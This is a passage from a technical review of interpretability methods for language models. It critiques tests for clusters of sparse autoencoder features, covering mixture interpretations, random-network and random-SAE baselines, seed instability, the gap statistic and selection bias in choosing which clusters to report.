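| Other 8 priority clusters | 4–26 | 0–20% | 0–16% | Neither |
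| 3 null clusters | 17–51 | 0–22% | 0% | Neither |

Five of the 13 priority clusters passed at least one version, and none of the three null clusters did. (One caption lists a null cluster as passing on interior examples, but this contradicts the table beneath it and the text.) This difference, which Levinson treats as the central result, is weak evidence because there were so few null clusters. If priority and null clusters were equally likely to pass, all five passes would still fall among the priority clusters 29% of the time.

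The very small p-values within clusters add little evidence. The test gives a value below $10^{-15}$ when the coordinates do better for all 50 tokens, but the 50 comparisons use the same passages, so they are far from independent.

A bigger problem is that features can pass the test when they only tile a subspace. Suppose three features fire in three equally common regions, one in each, and a token's log-probability is 0, 1 or 2 units above some baseline depending on the region. Although nothing is mixed, the coordinates explain all of the variance because they identify all three regions. The best single feature explains only 75%, because it can only separate its own region from the other two.

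A fairer comparison would give the rival model all the cluster's features, or at least as many as the coordinates have free dimensions. Levinson argues that interior examples are more informative because several features should matter there. But even for those examples, a triangle's coordinates have two free dimensions, while a single feature has one. Allowing a different best feature for each token only partly makes up for this difference.

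The use of log-probabilities is also questionable. If the coordinates are the model's probabilities for hidden states, the next token's probability should be a weighted average:

$$P(\text{token})=\sum_k b_k\,P(\text{token}\mid k)$$

If a token has probability 0.2 in one state and 0.002 in another, an even mixture of the two states gives it probability 0.101. Averaging the logarithms and converting back to a probability gives 0.02, about five times too low. Testing this formula on interior examples would come closer to testing what a mixture means.

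### The steering evidence

Levinson also added a direction towards one corner to the model's activations and had another language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, judge whether the resulting text matched that corner's description. Only eight priority clusters had corners that Qwen could recognise well enough in ordinary text. Their scores ranged from 0.118 to 0.419, while the null clusters scored 0.150 to 0.358. The best null cluster scored higher than all but one of the eight priority clusters. Each score is the highest from nine combinations of strength and duration, which raises all of them.

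The exception is 768_596, the only cluster that passed the prediction test and was also included in the steering test. Its corners seem to correspond to text in the third, first and second person. Levinson regards it as the strongest case because the two kinds of evidence agree. But any given cluster would rank first out of eight by chance one time in eight.

The details also fit tiling better than a mixture. Near each corner, a single feature accounts for 97% to 100% of the cluster's activation, and the coordinates lose their advantage in the interior. Qwen could hardly recognise the second-person corner, although more than three quarters of the near-corner examples were there. The features' descriptions (code, charities and conversation) don't match the corners' labels either. Cluster 512_181 is a better candidate because it passed on both kinds of examples, but no one has found a convincing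 meaning for its corners. Levinson presents the findings as preliminary and agrees that they don't establish that Gemma tracks hidden states this way.

### Telling a family, a tiled variable and a mixture apart

All three can produce a compact cluster of features that have sensible descriptions and seldom fire together. They differ most clearly on inputs that fall between the cluster's members.

| | Feature family | Tiled variable | Mixture |
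|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Breeds of dog | Temperature | Uncertainty between a diary and a news report |
| Order of the members | None required | Neighbours represent similar values | None required |
| Inputs between two members | Rare, or an unrelated combination | Fall along the curve, where neighbouring features overlap | Fall on the straight line between two corners |
| Prediction halfway between two members | No particular pattern | The value in between | An average of the two predictions |

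One experiment based on the last row is to move an activation from "cold" to "hot" and look at which words the model predicts halfway. If the model represents temperature as one continuous variable, "mild" should become more likely. If the model is only unsure between two states, "cold" and "hot" should both be likely, and "mild" should not become more likely.

Bhalla and colleagues found that predictions changed smoothly when they moved activations along their curves, but they passed through the average activation for each range of values in turn. The predictions would therefore pass through the intermediate values even if the ranges were separate concepts. Moving activations in a straight line between distant values, skipping the averages in between, would be more informative.

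When the days lie on a circle, the straight line between opposite days passes near the centre, which could represent uncertainty about the day. Engels and colleagues moved Mistral's activations to points inside the circle and found that the answer depended mainly on the angle, but they recorded only the highest-scoring day. The scores for all seven days would show whether the model becomes less certain towards the centre. If it does, the same plane holds both a continuous variable and a mixture.

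These experiments need inputs whose true position on the variable is known. That position is easy to determine for a temperature or a time such as late on Monday, but much harder for something like grammatical person or the style of a passage. Levinson says the lack of text labelled this way is the main obstacle to confirming mixtures in a language model.

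## Testing clusters against chance, untrained networks and repeated training

Levinson screened random groups of features alongside the real clusters, and three of the random groups passed. Other researchers have used narrower baselines. Li and colleagues shuffled labels and drew random directions, and Hollowell rebuilt the emotion vectors from token embeddings. A more general approach is to run the whole clustering procedure on data with no groups, on an untrained network, or on a second SAE trained from a different random seed.

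### K-means on a bell curve

Numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution have one peak and no gaps. K-means with two clusters cuts them at zero and places its centres at the averages of the two halves, which are $\pm\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx\pm0.80$. The total variance is 1, so the share of variance that the clusters explain is

$$\left(\sqrt{2/\pi}\right)^2=\frac{2}{\pi}\approx 0.64.$$

Splitting data that has no real groups into two clusters can still explain 64% of the variance. The average silhouette is about 0.55, which many analysts would accept as a sign of real groups.

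The share is smaller when the data spread over more directions. If a normal cloud has variance $\lambda_i$ along its principal axes, cutting it in half across the longest axis explains $(2/\pi)\,\lambda_1/\sum_i\lambda_i$ of the total variance. In Claude's emotion vectors, the first axis has 26% of the variance, so a smooth cloud of that shape would give about 17%. A cloud with equal variance in 2,304 dimensions would give 0.03%. The percentage depends mostly on the shape of the cloud, so it is poor evidence for clusters unless we compare it with the percentage for a smooth cloud of the same shape.

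### How close random directions come

The SAE that Li and colleagues studied has 16,384 decoder directions in 2,304 dimensions. If these were random vectors of length one, their squared cosine with any fixed direction would average 1/2,304, because the squared coordinates of such a vector add up to 1 and are equal on average. A typical cosine would therefore be about $1/\sqrt{2304}=1/48$, or 0.02.

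A vector's nearest neighbour has the largest of 16,383 such cosines. They are almost normally distributed, so the largest is near the value $c$ that we expect only one of them to exceed:

$$16{,}383\,\big(1-\Phi(48c)\big)\approx1\quad\Rightarrow\quad 48c\approx3.8\quad\Rightarrow\quad c\approx0.08,$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$. Every random vector thus has a neighbour about four times as close as a typical vector. Over all 134 million pairs, the closest has a cosine of about 0.12. A list of nearest neighbours always exists, and UMAP will draw a strong link to the first name on it.

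Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that the probability of two random directions in 2,304 dimensions having a cosine of 0.8 or more is below $10^{-320}$. Chance therefore can't explain a family of near-duplicates, but it could plausibly explain a cluster whose members have cosines of 0.1 with each other.

Real decoder directions are spread unevenly, which raises the cosines expected by chance. If their spread were equivalent to an even spread over 200 dimensions, the typical cosine would be about 0.07 and the nearest-neighbour cosine about 0.27. A fairer baseline would draw random vectors from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the real directions, then rescale them to length one.

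Nearest neighbours can also mislead because a few features are close to many concepts. In an SAE for GPT-2 small, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* reports a handful of decoder directions that were the closest match for dozens of unrelated concepts. The pattern recurred in three separately written sets of concepts. One possible cause is that all the concept vectors share a component, so the feature closest to that component would be close to all of them. An algorithm that links neighbours could join unrelated concepts through such a feature.

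### The gap statistic

The gap statistic is a standard way to compare a clustering with what the same algorithm finds in structureless data. Let $W_k$ be the sum of squared distances from the vectors to their cluster centres when there are $k$ clusters. The analyst generates $B$ reference datasets without clusters, runs the same algorithm on each, and computes

$$\mathrm{Gap}(k)=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\log W_k^{(b)}-\log W_k.$$

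A large gap means the real clusters are tighter than those in the reference data. The usual rule is to take the smallest $k$ for which $\mathrm{Gap}(k)\ge\mathrm{Gap}(k+1)-s_{k+1}$, where $s_{k+1}$ allows for random variation between the reference datasets. The result can be $k=1$, meaning no division. The silhouette is undefined for $k=1$ because it needs a neighbouring cluster.

On the bell curve, going from one cluster to two reduces $W$ to 36% of its original value, so $\log W$ falls by 1.01. The usual reference data are spread evenly over an interval, and splitting them in half reduces $W$ to 25%, so $\log W$ falls by 1.39. The gap is therefore smaller for two clusters than for one, and the rule correctly chooses one.

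Data can beat the reference without containing separate groups. Cutting an evenly filled ring into four arcs removes 81% of the variance, while cutting the reference, a filled square, into quarters removes only 75%. The gap rises from $k=1$ to $k=4$ even though the ring has no breaks. The reference has to match everything about the data except the clusters. For the emotion vectors, that would mean drawing points from a smooth cloud with the same covariance.

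### Interpretable features from untrained networks

Matching the covariance doesn't remove structure that comes from the text. An untrained network is a better control for this structure because it processes real text without having learned from it.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with its state before training and with two randomised copies. In one copy they replaced all the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In the other they kept the trained token embeddings and randomised the rest. As a control, they also fed the trained model a new random vector for every token, even when a word was repeated.

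A Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters described 100 features from each SAE, then used its descriptions in the fuzzing test. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random networks scored clearly lower than the trained ones. Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer model had also found a clear difference between trained and random networks.

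Heap and colleagues found that the features of trained and random models differed in how widely their activation spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random models it stayed low, so most features fired on only one or a few tokens. Such features pass the test because they are easy to describe.

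Random weights can preserve this structure because they treat every occurrence of a token consistently. If an input is a sparse sum of directions, $x=Dz$, then multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx=(WD)\,z,$$

which is a sparse sum with the same strengths $z$ and new directions $WD$. An SAE can recover the sparse strengths although $W$ contains nothing learned. Experiments with small random networks suggest that their nonlinear steps may even make the data sparser.

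Heap and colleagues originally titled their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The current title describes a fault in the metrics, which is the narrower claim their evidence supports. They say explicitly that SAEs may still capture more from trained networks than from untrained ones.

### What would happen to the clusters

Nobody seems to have published a clustering of features from an untrained transformer. The way these networks work suggests what one would find.

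If the other weights are randomised but the trained embeddings are kept, many direction-based clusters might survive. Multiplying by a large random matrix roughly preserves angles, so words with similar embeddings would still have similar activations. The cluster of compass directions in GPT-2 could well reappear. If the embeddings were randomised too, "northern" and "southern" would start from unrelated vectors, and clusters of similar words should mostly disappear from a map of directions.

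Clusters based on co-activation could appear even in a completely random network. A feature that fires on curly brackets will fire in computer code whatever the network's weights are, because code contains curly brackets. Grouping features by the passages they fire in would therefore probably separate code from English prose. If the lobes that Li and colleagues found in Gemma reappeared in a random network, they would be evidence about the Pile rather than about what Gemma has learned.

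### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised part of the SAE instead. They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In one version, they fixed the decoder directions at random values and trained only the encoder. In another, they fixed the encoder weights. In a third, they trained the decoder but kept each direction's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher.

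The table gives their results for one SAE design with about 160 active features. Probing measures how well the best feature, or the best five together, can identify concepts such as sentiment or topic. Causal editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact about a subject without altering others.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
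|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Feature descriptions scored 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the SAE whose directions were kept near their random starting values. Even with a random encoder, about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

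Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs. Across 30 comparisons in two language models, the trained SAE explained significantly more variance every time. It was also significantly better at single-feature probing in 21 comparisons and at causal editing in 20. The results better support the conclusion that an SAE can score well on these tests with largely random parts.

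They also consider whether groups of features could be meaningful even if single features are not. Their evidence against this is that the best baseline comes within 3% to 8% of the trained SAE when probing with five features. But those five features are the ones that best predict a given label and don't have to be similar to each other, so this is only weak evidence about clusters.

The SAE with fixed random directions would make a good null model for clusters. Its features respond to real text and many have sensible descriptions, but their directions were not learned, so any cluster of directions arose by chance. An analyst could have a language model name these clusters and count how many receive a convincing name.

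This SAE would also be a demanding control for the match in Gemma between which features fire together and which have related directions. The encoder learns to fire a feature where its direction helps to rebuild the activation. If a random direction points slightly towards "code", its feature should come to fire more on code. Features that fire together could then have related directions even though the SAE learned none of its directions.

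The SAE with restricted directions is less useful as a null model, because a cosine of 0.8 leaves room for real clusters. Many features could each add the same learned component $g$ to their own random starting point $r_j$:

$$d_j=0.8\,r_j+0.6\,g.$$

If the vectors on the right are perpendicular, any two of these features have a cosine of $0.6^2=0.36$, far above the 0.02 expected by chance. Each direction could therefore be close to random on its own, and together they could still form a clear cluster.

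### The same data with a different seed

An SAE's random starting weights affect which features it learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one component of Pythia-160M. Both SAEs saw the same eight billion tokens in the same order, and only the random seed differed.

Paulo and Belrose compared the SAEs by pairing their features one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the decoder directions and once using the encoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared. With nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight SAEs. In Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 features shared 30%.

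Many of the unshared features are interpretable. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 on the detection test. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to characters inside foreign words. On average, though, features that appeared in more SAEs had better descriptions.

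Larger dictionaries and more features active at once reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. SAEs trained with a penalty on feature activation shared more features than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of such penalised SAEs with small dictionaries had found overlaps above 90%.

If each feature reappeared independently at the 42% overlap, the second SAE would contain on average about three features from a cluster of seven, and all seven only 0.2% of the time. Any map of one dictionary therefore shows many features that another training run would not have produced.

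The seed also matters for comparisons between layers. The Gemma Scope team told Paulo and Belrose that all its SAEs started from the same seed. Korznikov and colleagues found that early in training, the decoder directions in one SAE had moved little from their starting points, even though reconstruction was already good. Similar maps for two layers of Gemma could therefore partly reflect the shared seed.

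### How much of the difference is real

Two features can have different directions and still fire on the same text. Suvorikova and colleagues compared SAEs with 64 features each in a tiny model trained on children's stories. On average, only 1.1% of features had a counterpart in another SAE with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7, but 29% to 31% had one with a co-activation of at least 0.7.

Part of this difference comes from how common the features are. Sixteen of the 64 fire on every token, and frequent features score well on co-activation even if they are unrelated. When Suvorikova and colleagues subtracted each feature's average firing, the average similarity of matched features fell from 0.57 to 0.48, which is still substantial. These SAEs therefore respond to text more similarly than the low overlap in their directions suggests.

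Their main method lets a feature in one SAE match several features in the other. It gives each feature a weight equal to its average squared firing strength, then finds the way to redistribute the weights of one SAE over the features of the other with the lowest total penalty. The penalty for moving weight between two features is higher if they rarely fire together. In one example, 98.75% of the weight of a feature for "mom", "dad" and "my" went to a similar feature in the second SAE, but this made up only 55% of the second feature's weight, so the second feature also corresponds to something else.

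When the comparison was repeated with larger SAEs on GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and another story model, the strongest features, with about half of the total weight, accounted for only 16% to 29% of the measured disagreement between seeds. The weakest features, with a tenth of the weight, accounted for 28% to 40%. Most of the strong features fire on punctuation and common function words. The seeds therefore disagree mostly about the weaker features, which include most of the specific concepts that researchers want to cluster.

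*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also reports that the features that recur across seeds carry most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict text, while the others mostly respond to rare spellings and word forms. But in models with a few extreme activation values, Delisle and Tan found that the most important features were the least likely to recur.

### Why groups could be more stable than their members

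An SAE may divide the same region of activation space differently each time it is trained, as with the circle of days. If one SAE covers a circle with three evenly spaced features and a second learns the same three rotated by 60 degrees, each feature's closest match in the other SAE has a cosine similarity of only 0.5. The two groups still span the same plane.

Averaging also makes groups more stable. Take a cluster of $m$ features in each SAE, and let any two of these features have a cosine of $\rho$, whether they come from the same SAE or from different ones. The cosine between the two cluster averages is

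$$\frac{m\rho}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With ten features and $\rho=0.3$, it is 0.81, although no individual feature has a match above 0.3.

The same formula shows that this kind of stability can mislead. If all the directions in both SAEs share a small component that gives every pair a cosine of 0.01, the averages of two random groups of 1,000 features have a cosine of 0.91. So a stable cluster average is evidence of a real group only if it is more stable than the average of a random group of the same size.

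In the closest thing to a direct test, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* finds that SAEs trained from different seeds can recover the same subspace even when their individual features don't match. In artificial data with known multidimensional features, SAEs also recovered the subspaces but not a consistent set of directions within them. This fits Bhalla and colleagues' finding that different SAEs represent the points of one variable in similar ways. But recovering the same subspace doesn't guarantee recovering the same cluster, because a clustering algorithm still has to identify which features belong to the subspace, and its results may differ for each SAE.

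*PhysSAE* (2026) draws a similar conclusion for networks that solve equations from physics. Features from SAEs trained on one network with different seeds had a low average matched cosine, about 0.35, but a measure of how localised the causal effects were stayed stable across separately trained physics networks. Because the first result compares SAEs and the second compares networks, a cleaner test would also compute the causal measure for each SAE seed.

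No published study seems to have clustered several SAEs separately and measured whether the same groups return. Adjusted mutual information cannot do this directly, since the two groupings contain different features. The transport method can. For a cluster $I$ in one SAE and a cluster $J$ in another, Suvorikova and colleagues define the share of $I$'s weight that goes to $J$:

$$\theta_{I,J}=\frac{\sum_{i\in I}\sum_{j\in J}P_{ij}}{\sum_{i\in I}a_i},$$

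where $a_i$ is the weight of feature $i$ and $P_{ij}$ is the amount that goes from $i$ to $j$. So far they have used groups chosen by firing strength rather than by meaning. Applied to clusters, a high share would mean that the group returned even if its members changed. Random groups with the same sizes and firing frequencies would provide the baseline.

The method used to match features also affects the result. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both a loose measure, in which several features may have the same counterpart, and a strict one-to-one measure. The loose measure suits clusters better because it allows one SAE to have two features where another has one. But it uses the absolute value of the cosine, so it counts opposite directions as a match, which would be a mistake for clusters of concepts that have opposites.

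### Real clusters against decoys

Another kind of test is to see whether people or language models can tell a real cluster from a mixture. One researcher tried this with clusters of individual token activations, not concept vectors, from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researcher used k-means to divide a million activations from layer 20 into 64 clusters, then repeatedly split each cluster in two until there were 2,048.

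In each of 500 trials, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash compared two sets of 20 short passages, with one token marked in each passage. One set came from a single cluster, and the other contained one passage from each of 20 different clusters. Gemini picked out the real cluster about 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For features of an SAE, it succeeded about 79% of the time.

The comparison with SAE features is unfair, as the researcher partly acknowledges. The test used the 20 passages closest to a cluster's centre. With 64 clusters, those were the closest 0.01% of about 161,000 candidates. An SAE feature had only about 39 candidates on average, so its 20 passages included many weak ones.

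The score of 97% shows that passages near a cluster's centre have something recognisable in common. In many cases they may share only the marked word. Several clusters contained mostly the word "in", and Gemini could easily distinguish 20 marked copies of "in" from 20 different words. An untrained network might score well for the same reason.

The test doesn't show that the clusters are separate. Even in a space with no gaps, the 20 activations closest to any point would tend to come from similar passages. The test lacks a baseline of randomly chosen activations, each grouped with its 20 nearest neighbours. If Gemini did equally well on those, the score would be evidence that nearby activations come from similar passages, not that k-means had found natural boundaries. The score also leaves out passages near the boundaries, where cluster assignments are most likely to be arbitrary.

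The researcher also replaced one token's activation with a cluster's centre and had Qwen continue the text. In one example, Qwen continued a line of Java code as though its last word had been "org". This shows the centre works as a substitute for a typical activation, but an ordinary activation from the same region might have worked just as well.

The decoy test could be adapted to clusters of features. The judge would compare passages that activate different members of one cluster with passages that activate features from different clusters. The passages for each feature should cover its full range of activation strengths, not just the strongest. A harder version would replace one member with a similar feature from just outside the cluster and ask the judge to find it. If the judge could do so, that would be evidence that the cluster's boundary is in the right place.

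### Choosing *k* and choosing which clusters to show

An analyst can bias a fair test by trying many settings, such as the number of clusters, the seed, the distance and the linkage, and then choosing which result to report. If a clustering of structureless data has a 5% chance of looking convincing, 20 independent attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one that does. Attempts on the same data are not independent, so the true chance is lower, but it is still well above 5%.

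The ten emotion clusters and the best of five co-activation coefficients both came from choices like this. These are fine for exploring data, but they weaken any test on the same data.

One remedy is to repeat the choice on the null data. An analyst who tries $k$ from 2 to 50 and keeps the best silhouette score should do the same on the random data. Another remedy is to choose on one part of the data and test on the rest. To find the features responsible for a difference between two topics, Suvorikova and colleagues selected ten features using half of the documents and estimated their contribution on the other half.

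Choosing which clusters to display has an even larger effect. HDBSCAN found about 1,300 clusters in one GPT-2 layer. If all the groups in a clustering that size were meaningless, but 1% looked coherent by accident, there would be 13 convincing examples to display.

A random sample of clusters is far more informative than a few good examples. If an analyst draws 30 clusters at random and all 30 pass a blind test, the analyst can be 95% confident that at most about 10% of all the clusters would fail. Publishing any clusters that fail would also let readers judge how strict the test was.
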